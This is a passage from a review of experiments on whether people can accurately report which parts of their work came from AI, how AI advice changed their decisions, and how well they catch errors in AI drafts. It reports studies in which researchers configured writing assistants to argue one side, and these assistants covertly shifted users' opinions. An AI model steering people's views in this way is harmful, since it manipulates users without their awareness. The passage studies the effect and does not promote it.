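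The conditions also made accurate reporting easier than it would be in a sign-off. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. They reported straight afterwards, on a list of attributes they had just used a hundred times, and had received no advice on their choices. Even so, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits, including how much insight people thought they had, predicted who would do well. In contrast, a student thesis by Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 people choosing between foods with nine attributes correctly named the factor that mattered most in their choices. That is barely above the 11% expected from random guessing, but with only 27 choices per person, the estimates of what really mattered must have been rough.

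### Predictions for sign-offs

Errors in source claims should be most common where the human and AI contributions look alike. If a chatbot writes in a lawyer's style, directly in the lawyer's document, there is little to distinguish its sentences from the lawyer's later, and revision leaves even less. Researchers can test this by keeping the AI's text in a separate window or a different typeface for half the participants, then asking all of them who wrote what. If participants who saw the AI's text kept separate make just as many errors as the others, similarity is not the main problem.

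Delay should make people less accurate both about where material came from and about why they decided as they did. People lose the details that identify a source, and Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as people forget what was in front of them when they decided. A doctor who signs minutes after a consultation is in a much better position than a lawyer who has to say, months after filing, which passages a program drafted. Researchers could test this by asking different people the same questions after different delays and scoring the answers against the logs.

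Asking people why they decided should produce more errors than asking what they did. "Did you open the scan before you read the draft?" is about an action the radiologist probably attended to. "Did the draft affect your reading?" requires the radiologist to judge how they would have read the scan without it. Still, given Morris and colleagues' results, it would be too strong to predict that answers to "why" will be worthless. A recruiter who has used an AI score in a hundred similar decisions may be able to say fairly accurately how much weight they usually give it. The same recruiter should do worse on whether the score changed the outcome for one applicant, and worse still if the AI influenced the decision through something that does not seem like a reason, such as the order of the list. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen, such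 as the draft's failure to raise the cardiac question in the chest-pain case.

The errors should go in both directions. People who think of AI as just a tool will tend to report too little influence, and people who believe it is highly persuasive may report too much. An experiment on sign-offs therefore needs observers as well as signers. If strangers who know only that a doctor used a certain AI tool can estimate its influence as accurately as the doctor can, the doctor's statement is no more informative about that influence than a stranger's guess.

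## Experiments on remembering which parts came from AI

The source monitoring framework predicts that people will confuse their own contributions with an AI's, but most of the classic experiments used human partners or word puzzles. Zindulka and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether people can remember what came from an AI. Participants worked with a chatbot while software recorded how each idea and each sentence came about. About a week later, they tried to remember where each had come from.

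### A source test after a week

The 184 participants were paid adults in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies. About three-quarters used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or help employees spot scam emails. They entered five ideas per problem, of one to three keywords each, and then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas.

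Participants used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for half the ideas and half the sentences. They had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting. For the rest, the software blocked both the chatbot and pasting. Each sentence therefore came from one of four workflows: the person supplied both the idea and the sentence, the AI supplied both, the AI supplied only the idea, or the AI supplied only the sentence.

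In the second session, participants saw 40 of their own sentences and 20 new ones. They said whether they remembered working on each one. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support, and how sure they were of each answer, from 0 to 100. The keywords did not appear again. Nobody had told participants there would be a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed that one was coming.

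| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea source correct | Sentence source correct | Confidence about the idea | Confidence about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 | 86 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 | 83 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 | 83 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 | 83 |

The percentages are a statistical model's predictions for a typical participant. Across all participants, 65.8% of answers about ideas and 72.8% of answers about sentences were correct. The sentence figure is lower than all four model predictions for sentences, perhaps because some people did much worse than the typical participant. The order of the workflows is therefore more certain than the exact percentages.

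In every workflow, people remembered fairly well whether they or the AI had written a sentence. They were much worse at remembering where the ideas came from, and they did worse than chance when the idea came from the AI but they had put it into words themselves.

The wording seems to have misled participants. They said "with AI" for 38% of the AI's ideas that they had worded themselves and for 36% of their own ideas that the AI had worded, so their answers about mixed work contained almost no information about where an idea came from. Some memory of the source shows up only when comparing ideas worded by the same party. Among sentences participants had written themselves, they said "with AI" for 38% of the AI's ideas but only 8% of their own.

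This fits the earlier finding that people more often claim an idea as theirs after improving it. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that ideas are abstract and leave little visual detail to remember, so a weakly remembered idea can feel like one's own, particularly after one has developed it. A simpler possibility is that people judged who had written a sentence by its style and assumed that the idea had the same source. In a final questionnaire, 58% said that features such as tone, grammar or length had helped them decide.

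If people did reason this way, the good result for all-AI work is partly luck, since the assumption is correct in that case. Zindulka and colleagues argue that style did not play a large role, because their participants correctly identified the source of 80 to 90% of sentences, while people asked to spot AI-written text in other studies were right only 50 to 55% of the time. But those people were judging strangers' writing, and people can probably tell a chatbot's prose from their own more easily.

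The table also leaves out sentences that participants did not recognise, because participants skipped the source questions for those. Predicted recognition fell from about 98% for all-human work to 88% for all-AI work. Participants also claimed to have worked on 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they knew from the first session, and on 18% of those about entirely new problems. Someone who signs for a long document might likewise sincerely remember working on a paragraph that they never saw.

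### Memory, guesses and confidence

A correct answer can come from memory or from a lucky guess. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues used a processing-tree model, which breaks each answer into steps and estimates a probability for each. The first step is recognising the item, which had an estimated probability of 86% for both ideas and sentences. The second is remembering the source of a recognised item, estimated at 39% for ideas and 62% for sentences. If people did not remember the source, they guessed.

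Out of 100 ideas, a participant would recognise 86, remember the source of about 34 and guess the source of the other 52. When guessing, people said "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences, so they leaned slightly towards claiming ideas as their own and attributing sentences to AI.

The model describes average behaviour and cannot explain the 37.7% accuracy, because it uses the same probabilities for ideas in all four workflows. A participant who remembered nothing and said "with AI" 43% of the time would still be right about 43% of the AI's ideas. For people to do worse than that, something must have led them to the wrong answer, and the most likely cause is that the wording was their own.

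Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their average confidence about idea sources stayed between 79 and 85 in all four workflows, although accuracy ranged from 38% to 92%. In all-human work, people were about 11 points more confident when right than when wrong. In mixed work, the difference was less than two points and could have been chance. When the AI had the idea and the person worded it, more confident answers were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right (correlation −0.09).

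At the end, participants estimated how many answers they had got right. On average they overestimated by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on ideas had not done reliably better than the rest. At least for ideas in mixed work, an employer who accepted only the claims staff felt sure about would not get much more trustworthy information about what came from AI.

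### What a declaration would contain

Suppose a consultant writes a report with 40 recommendations. The AI proposed 20, which the consultant put into words, and the consultant thought of the other 20, which the AI put into words. A week later the client asks which ideas came from the AI. At the rates in the experiment, the expected answers are:

- AI ideas that the consultant declares as the AI's: 20 × 0.377 ≈ 7.5
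- The consultant's own ideas that the consultant declares as the AI's: 20 × (1 − 0.640) = 7.2
- Total that the consultant declares as the AI's: about 15, of which about half are wrong

The consultant also claims the remaining 12 or 13 AI ideas as their own. Counting both kinds of error, about 20 of the 40 attributions are wrong, as many as one would expect from tossing a coin for each recommendation. The total is less misleading than the list because the errors partly cancel out, so the client hears that "about 15" ideas came from AI when the correct number is 20.

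That total is close to the truth only because the AI supplied half the ideas. At the same rates, the consultant would again declare about 15 AI ideas if the AI had supplied all 40 and the consultant had worded them, and about 14 if the consultant had thought of all 40 and the AI had worded them. A declared total of 15 could therefore come from a report with 0, 20 or 40 AI ideas.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the consultant recognises every recommendation, that each idea came entirely from one side, and that the rates for a typical participant apply to a different person and task. The versions with 0 and 40 AI ideas extrapolate furthest from the data, because participants switched between workflows throughout the session. A consultant who used AI for every idea in a report would probably remember having worked that way and could say so. The experiment did not test general statements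 about how someone used AI, which may well be more accurate than its results suggest.

Knowing who wrote the words would help the client. Suppose the version history shows that the consultant wrote all 40 recommendations, half of them based on AI ideas. The consultant would then attribute about nine ideas to the AI, seven or eight of them correctly. They would claim the other 31 as their own, but about 40% of those would be the AI's. When someone has written the text themselves, their statement that an idea came from the AI deserves more trust than a statement that it did not.

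### How far the result carries over

The experiment's results are hard to apply directly to doctors or lawyers. Participants had no professional reason to remember anything, and nothing depended on their short texts. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and people may find the style of newer models harder or easier to recognise. Participants also had no chat history to consult, whereas many professionals have one.

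The task may also have been unusually confusing, since it involved 40 similar items from constantly alternating workflows. But it was simpler than ordinary work in that each step had a single recorded source. When a doctor and a program take turns revising a note, it may be impossible to say whose a sentence is. Even in the experiment, the record showed only whether someone had used the chatbot for a step. If a participant typed their own idea into the chat and pasted back a tidier version, the software recorded AI support, but the participant could reasonably remember the idea as theirs.

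The researchers did not include a group that worked with a human partner, so the results do not show that AI confuses people more than a colleague would. They also did not test anyone on the same day, so it is unknown how much better people would do if they signed within minutes.

An experiment with programming students suggests that signing an attestation promptly might not solve the whole problem. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 students solve three problems in the programming language C, using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but did worse on questions about the tasks and their solutions immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). The gap was about the same 48 hours later (39% against 52%), so the ChatGPT users remembered less from the start and did not forget noticeably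 faster. The questions tested memory of the content, not of where it came from, but someone who takes in few details may struggle to say which parts came from AI even on the same day.

The ChatGPT group considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the other group. The difference is in the expected direction, but nobody can tell whether 45% was accurate without a record of who wrote the code. According to *Authorship Drift* (2026), earlier studies found differences between the authorship people claim and what they contributed, but few examined both systematically.

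In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Silva de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) made such a comparison for coding agents, programs that can plan a change, edit many files and save the result with little supervision. Eighteen pairs of students at a Latin American university had one week to build an application with agents. They had to label each commit (a saved set of changes) as written by the agent, written by a student, or written by the agent and edited by a student. In the week after the deadline, 33 students answered a survey about their part in the work. The median student claimed 50% of the ideas and 20% of the code.

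For 15 of these students, the researchers could compare the share of code they claimed with the labels on their own commits. The two were unrelated (correlation 0.02). Eleven of the 15 had never labelled a commit as including any of their own code, yet the median share they claimed was also 20%.

Forgetting is probably not the main reason for this mismatch, since the work was so recent. One student claimed 55% of the code because "the ideas, structure, and modeling" had come before the agent started, although none of that student's 46 commits was labeled as done by hand. This student seems to have counted design as code. The labels are also weak ground truth, because they relied on the students' honesty and care, and a label for edited code does not show how much someone edited. With only 15 students, the estimate is imprecise. The study is better evidence that people mean different things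 by "my share of the code" than that they misremember it.

No direct replication of the source test seems to have appeared by early December 2026, whether with code, agents or professionals doing their own work. The evidence for the large gap between mixed and consistent workflows therefore comes from a single experiment, though it was preregistered and had a good record of what happened.

### Knowing the source and not naming it

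People can also misstate the source of a text even when they remember it correctly. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) reported two experiments from 2022, before the scientific publishers they cite had set rules on crediting AI. They studied whether people felt a text was their own (felt ownership) and whom they named as its author (declared authorship).

In the smaller experiment, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft for another, chose the third from three AI texts and accepted an AI text unchanged for the fourth. The AI was GPT-3, an early large language model. Participants then uploaded the cards to a blog-style website and typed an author's name into an empty field. They mostly said the text of the three AI-generated cards should belong to the AI, but for each of these cards, only six or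 seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

Participants had produced the cards in the same session, so they are unlikely to have forgotten where the words came from. Their comments suggest that they thought people could use AI and still be the author. Several described AI as a tool, and one compared the practice to the long-established trade of ghostwriting. Seventeen of the 30 thought that labelling AI-assisted text should not be mandatory. On this view of authorship, signing one's own name is not a false statement, because the field was for the author's name and not the source of the words.

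In the larger experiment, 96 people received two finished postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a menu that included the AI, and 71 of the 96 credited it, while 79 credited a human ghostwriter. How strongly participants felt the text was theirs only weakly predicted whether they named the AI (correlation 0.24). The share crediting the AI rose from about a fifth in the smaller experiment to about three-quarters, which suggests that people disclose AI much more often when the form reminds them that they can. But the larger experiment also differed in that participants had no hand in writing any of the texts.

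These disclosure rates are now mainly of historical interest, because both the tools and the norms have changed. The distinction between felt ownership and declared authorship still matters. A signer may leave out a disclosure because they forgot, because they remembered but thought of AI as a tool like a spell-checker, or because they wanted to hide it, and the empty field doesn't show which.

In *Who's driving?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues looked for a related gap among professionals. They used 125 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with creative workers and the AI company Anthropic had published. Many interviewees described handing a large part of a project to AI and then insisted that they were in full control. Vintar and colleagues suspected self-deception.

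The researchers first counted phrases, treating "I use AI" as a sign of AI agency and "I make decisions" as a sign of human agency. Phrases suggesting AI agency were most common where people described their workflow and less common where they said who drove the creative decisions. An automated comparison of the phrases' meanings found a similar shift. Finally, nine creative professionals rated the AI's contribution to each project without seeing the interviewee's answer about who was in charge. On average, they gave the AI 32 out of 100 for ideas and 24 for authorship.

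Vintar and colleagues conclude that creators often underestimate AI's part, but add that their results support this only weakly. The support may be even weaker than they suggest, because the questions alone could produce much of the shift. Someone asked how AI fits into their process will naturally talk about AI, while someone asked who makes the decisions will talk about deciding. The raters also never saw the finished works, each field had only one rater, and the design rater always scored the AI's authorship as zero because an AI cannot legally be an author.

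In one interview, a photographer claimed to be driving the creative decisions most of the time, but the rater gave the AI 90 out of 100 for both ideas and authorship. The photographer was editing clothing pictures for a client, and the edits had to match real garments exactly. The photographer may have decided almost everything about what the pictures should show while the AI did almost all of the drawing. If so, the photographer's claim could be accurate, and a sign-off that covered only "contribution" would not distinguish making the decisions from making the images.

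Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, describe a different error, in which people treat work they produced with a large language model (LLM) as evidence of their own ability. A programmer might take a working application as proof of a skill they do not have, even if they remember exactly which functions the LLM wrote. The paper is a conceptual proposal based on earlier research and informal observation, and it does not include a controlled test. If the error is common, it would matter most for claims about competence, such as those in job applications.

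## Experiments on whether people notice how AI changed their decision

A doctor who says "I would have decided the same anyway" is estimating D₀, the decision they would have made without the AI.

Researchers can check each participant's estimate of the AI's influence if participants record a judgment before seeing its advice. They can also randomly assign participants to receive advice, opposite advice or no advice. Comparing these groups can show that some of a group's statements about influence are false, but not which ones. Without a first judgment or a comparison group, researchers can't check such statements.

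### Physicians who changed their minds

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 420 primary care physicians in the United States online about an invented patient, a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians first rated, on a five-point scale, whether she would be a good candidate for an antidepressant or for a formal ADHD assessment. They then read about a fictional AI tool called MedAssist and saw its recommendation, which the researchers varied at random. Finally, they decided for or against the prescription or referral (both called "treatment" below) and said whether they would have decided differently without MedAssist.

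| First view | AI's recommendation | Physicians | Changed from first view | Said they would have decided differently without AI | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against treatment | Against | 33 | 6 (18.2%) | 2 (6.1%) | 2 |
| Against treatment | For | 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 8 (26.7%) | 5 |
| For treatment | Against | 181 | 39 (21.5%) | 48 (26.5%) | 21 |
| For treatment | For | 176 | 8 (4.5%) | 12 (6.8%) | 1 |

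The counts in the table are whole numbers that reproduce the percentages, odds ratios and confidence intervals that Ryan and colleagues published. The last column is derived from a measure they call fidelity. To calculate it, they took each physician's final decision, reversed it if the physician said the AI had made the difference, and checked whether the result matched the physician's first view. Physicians pass if they changed their decision and said the AI had made the difference, or if they did neither. In the second row, the published odds ratios imply that 12 of the 30 passed. If k physicians did both, then 30 − 20 − 8 + k did neither, so 2k + 2 = 12 and k = 5.

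The second row covers the physicians who opposed treatment before the AI recommended it. Two-thirds of them switched, but only 26.7% said they would have decided differently without the AI. That group included just 5 of the 20 physicians who switched. The other three had kept their original view.

Some of these 20 physicians would probably have switched anyway. In the first row, the AI agreed that the patient should not have treatment, yet 18.2% of physicians ended up choosing it. If the same share of the 30 would have switched regardless, that accounts for five or six of the switches, and the AI caused the other 14 or 15 (66.7% − 18.2% = 48.5%). Based on the percentages alone, the share of swayed physicians who acknowledged the AI's influence could then be at most 55%, up from 40%. Based on the counts, even if all five acknowledgements came from physicians the AI had swayed, only about a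 third of those physicians noticed or admitted its influence.

This correction may be too small. The physicians in the first row also saw advice, and the AI's agreement may have kept some of them from changing their minds. The number of reports in the second row would be right only if 40% of the physicians would have switched without the AI. That seems high, but the two questions differed enough that many physicians could have switched without it. A physician can doubt that a patient is a good candidate for an ADHD assessment and still refer her, because a referral does little harm. If the group "against treatment" included physicians who had neither agreed nor disagreed, some of the apparent switches were undecided physicians making up their minds. The group was also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 49% to 81% for switching and about 14% to 44% for reporting an influence.

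The error went the other way when the AI advised against a treatment that the physician had favoured. Slightly more physicians said the AI had influenced them (26.5%) than changed their decision (21.5%). Only 21 physicians did both. Another 18 changed their decision without acknowledging the AI's influence, and 27 said the AI had made the difference although they had kept to their first view.

These errors almost cancel out in the totals. Across the two rows where the AI disagreed with the physician, 59 of 211 physicians changed their decision and 56 reported an influence, but only 26 did both. The similar totals therefore don't show that individual physicians knew whether the AI had influenced them. Among the 155 who denied that the AI had made a difference, 21% had switched to the AI's side, compared with 28% of all 211, so a denial was only slightly better evidence than no statement at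 all. An admission was more informative, since 46% of those who reported an influence had switched.

Forgetting is unlikely to explain much of this, because the whole survey took 10 to 15 minutes. Ryan and colleagues suggest that liability may play a part. A physician may see more legal risk in refusing a treatment that the software has explicitly recommended, and then feel a need to "cover their tracks", deliberately or not, when their final decision contradicts their first. Some of the 15 switchers who denied the influence may therefore have known about it. If so, the problem could be worse in practice, where a patient can sue and the AI's output may be in the file. But liability does not explain why 27 physicians who had overruled the AI said that it had changed their decision. Some of them may have misread the question, which asked them to imagine not having the AI's recommendation and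 say whether their decision would have been different. In the bottom row, where the AI only agreed with the physicians, 12 of 176 also reported an influence, though only one of those 12 had changed their decision.

Only 420 of the 10,000 physicians invited gave usable answers, and their answers affected no real patients. Real cases give physicians more information and more reason to think carefully, which might make them less open to the AI's advice or more aware of it.

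*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) analysed other answers from the same 420 physicians. Those with experience of AI agreed more strongly that the AI's result had contributed to their final decision, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They may have relied on it more, noticed its effect more easily or felt less embarrassed about saying so. A physician could truthfully say that the AI contributed to a decision without it having changed that decision, for example if it confirmed their first view.

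### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

If researchers assign advice at random, they can test people's claims about its influence without recording their judgments beforehand. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers, followed by a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was right and said whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

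The advice clearly affected participants' judgments in both versions, and it reversed the majority view in the version with the stranger on the bridge. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it.

To check this, Krügel and colleagues reconstructed the judgment each person claimed they would have made without the advice. If someone said their judgment would have been the same, the researchers kept it, and if not, they reversed it. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. If participants' claims had been accurate, the reconstructed judgments should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, they still leaned towards the advice people had read, in both dilemmas and whether or not participants knew it came from ChatGPT.

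In three of the four comparisons, the reconstruction did not reduce the effect of the advice. Reversing a person's judgment makes the groups more alike if that person followed the advice and less alike if they went against it. The people who reported an influence must therefore have gone against the advice about as often as they followed it. Similarly, of the 56 physicians in Ryan and colleagues' study who reported an influence from opposing advice, 30 had kept their first view.

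One weakness is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. They planned this before the experiment, but it may have made the randomised groups less comparable. For example, people may remember advice better if it convinced them, and one of the two arguments may have been more memorable than the other.

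Participants thought other people were easier to sway. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice. The advice had much the same effect when the researchers attributed the identical text to a human moral advisor, so the problem may be with advice in general more than with AI. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military cadets, also found that advice from a robot and from a human shifted moral judgments by similar amounts.

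People who deny that AI advice influenced them can be right, because advice does not always affect decisions. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice affected some kinds of decision but not others. For instance, advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

### Prescribing in hospital

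Researchers at Imperial College London measured how AI influenced the amounts of fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) that doctors prescribed for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have no agreed correct dose, so their prescriptions vary widely even without AI. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation listing the patient data that had mattered most.

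The AI's suggestion shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with prescriptions made without advice, and by 85 when it came with an explanation. The doctors' later ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations.

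That conclusion is reasonable, but it tells us little about whether people can accurately report how AI influenced them. A doctor can find an explanation useful because it gives them a reason to reject the advice. The explanations also had no clear effect beyond that of the suggested dose, so there was hardly any influence for the ratings to reflect.

The team later used a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used data from 19 physicians who wore glasses that recorded where they looked. A screen displayed the AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The physicians rated the explanations fairly useful overall (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but their rating of each kind did not correlate with how often they looked at it. With so few participants,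 the study could easily have missed a real correlation. Looking is also an imperfect measure of use, since a chart takes less time to read than a paragraph.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported the prescriptions from the same simulation. Each of 38 physicians examined six patients, chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. They changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%). No group chose twice without seeing advice, so some changes may have come simply from having another chance to think.

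For each dose, the researchers also calculated how far the physician had moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means the physician adopted it. A physician who first chose 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would score 0.5. This measure would suit a sign-off better than a yes-or-no question, because a physician could say "I moved about halfway" and that statement could be checked against the record. Festor and colleagues did not report asking physicians for such estimates, so the results show how often doses changed but not whether the physicians knew why.

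The physicians were open to advice but still judged it critically. In a third of the trials, the researchers deliberately made the recommendation dangerous. The physicians said they would stop 83% of these recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones.

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that clinicians can identify and ignore incorrect AI advice. 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals decided whether each of 12 invented patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They had an AI's recommendation for some patients and only the standard information for the others. Many decisions were similar with and without the AI. The clinicians used the AI's explanations only 9% of the time when they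 were available.

For many of these decisions, "I would have decided the same anyway" was probably true. Similar totals could hide changes in opposite directions, but a tool that gives everyone the same advice on a patient is unlikely to push many people in each direction. Where the AI made a clear difference, it made clinicians less likely to switch a patient to tablets. Ryan and colleagues had suggested that physicians are especially inclined to follow AI when it recommends taking action. In the antibiotic study, the advice that affected decisions was to leave the treatment unchanged, so it isn't safe to assume that only recommendations to act have an effect.

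### Writing assistants with an opinion

AI can also influence a decision without recommending anything. When a manager writes a reference or an official drafts reasons for a refusal, an autocomplete tool may supply arguments before the writer has settled on a view. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared when writers paused, and they could accept it word by word.

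People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. Their opinions in a later survey also moved toward that side, though less. For instance, 45% of those with the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

Most participants did not report noticing the assistant's influence. Only 34% of those who already shared its opinion, and about 20% of those who did not, agreed that it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. But these answers are not necessarily wrong. The assistant could have produced a gap of ten percentage points in the survey by changing the answers of just one person in ten, and more people than that reported an influence. The effect on the posts was larger and probably reached more people, but it is also an average, and Jakesch and colleagues had not recorded anyone's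 opinion beforehand.

The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because asking in advance might have made them feel bound by their first answer. These recalled opinions also differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant participants had used. The difference is small, but it suggests that the AI affected people's memory of their earlier opinion, much as discussion with a persuasive opponent affected students' memory of their views on school busing in the 1970s. Someone who signs a statement about AI's influence on their decision has to rely on the same kind of memory.

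The experiment tests more clearly whether people noticed the assistant's bias, because everyone with an assistant had a biased one. Independent raters judged that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Yet only 10% of participants who shared its opinion, and 30% of those who did not, disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. People seem to be worse at spotting bias they agree with, which is a problem for any reviewer who is supposed to notice a tool's bias.

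*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who wrote with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the opinions of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so a version history showing that someone typed every word themselves would not prove that the AI had no influence.

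In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not. Most participants with an assistant denied that it had influenced them. Because opinions were recorded beforehand, this is stronger evidence than the 2023 experiment, but we still cannot tell from the published averages which denials were false.

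The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. People can know that a tool is biased without knowing which of their thoughts came from it, so this result is discouraging for rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias.

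Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a plausible explanation of why people miss the influence. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing task like the one about social media, replaying each session to show participants which suggestions had appeared and how they had responded. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions and found that people's topics followed the assistant's. Those with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with a positive one wrote more about global connections. The median writer with an assistant accepted only 28 words of a 112-word text.

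In the interviews, many people reasoned that the text was theirs because they had been free to accept or reject each suggestion. One person denied any influence, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. Participants controlled what went into the text, but not which ideas were suggested to them. Even suggestions they disagreed with could steer them, because they started writing counterarguments to points they might never have raised. A recruiter who rejects half of an AI's comments on an applicant may feel independent for the same reason, even though the AI has chosen which points the recruiter thinks about.

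Some participants did notice the AI's influence. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions. After watching a replay of the session, this participant acknowledged that the suggestions had introduced topics they had not intended to cover. Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. The replay may have helped them see this, but the study had no comparison group that answered from memory.

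People may also endorse an AI's text without asking whether they would have written it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph about each statement. An AI then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most were minor.

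Participants had less reason to leave a paragraph alone when the AI had only a number from 0 to 100, and so had to supply all the reasons itself, than when it had their full text and might have captured their view. They still edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs written from a number. They may have agreed with reasons they had not thought of, or they may not have cared enough to change them. Either way, a writer could sincerely sign the paragraph as "my own opinion" even though its arguments were not the ones they had given a few minutes earlier.

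## Experiments on how well people check AI output and judge their own checking

A claim to have reviewed something is ambiguous, though it seems easier to get right than a claim about influence because it concerns something the signer did. A doctor who says "I reviewed it" about an AI draft may mean that they opened it, examined it, or would have caught an error. A computer log can show that they opened it. A doctor usually knows whether they have just examined it, which means reading it and comparing it with something such as the patient's record. But the patient's safety depends on whether the doctor would have caught an error, and reading the draft doesn't guarantee that.

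Reviewers have little chance to learn how good they are at catching errors, because they usually don't find out about the ones they miss. If a doctor corrects three drafts in every hundred, there may have been only three with errors, or there may have been nine, six of which went out to patients. The doctor can't tell which unless someone is harmed or complains. Researchers can measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting a known number of errors in the drafts.

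A sign-off can be true even when c is low. A doctor who read every line of a draft but missed a wrong dose still examined it. To show that a review claim was wrong, an experiment must also record what reviewers said about their own checking, and few do.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated a task that many doctors now do every day, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area edited and "sent" replies to 18 patient messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes,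 as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted messages, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Review therefore reduced the share of messages containing an error from 22% to about 15%. Serious errors are probably rarer in practice, but reviewers may be no better at finding them. Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 sound drafts had made the physicians less vigilant.

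Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. An auditor who looked at their edit history would see signs of a real review and correctly conclude that these physicians had worked on the text.

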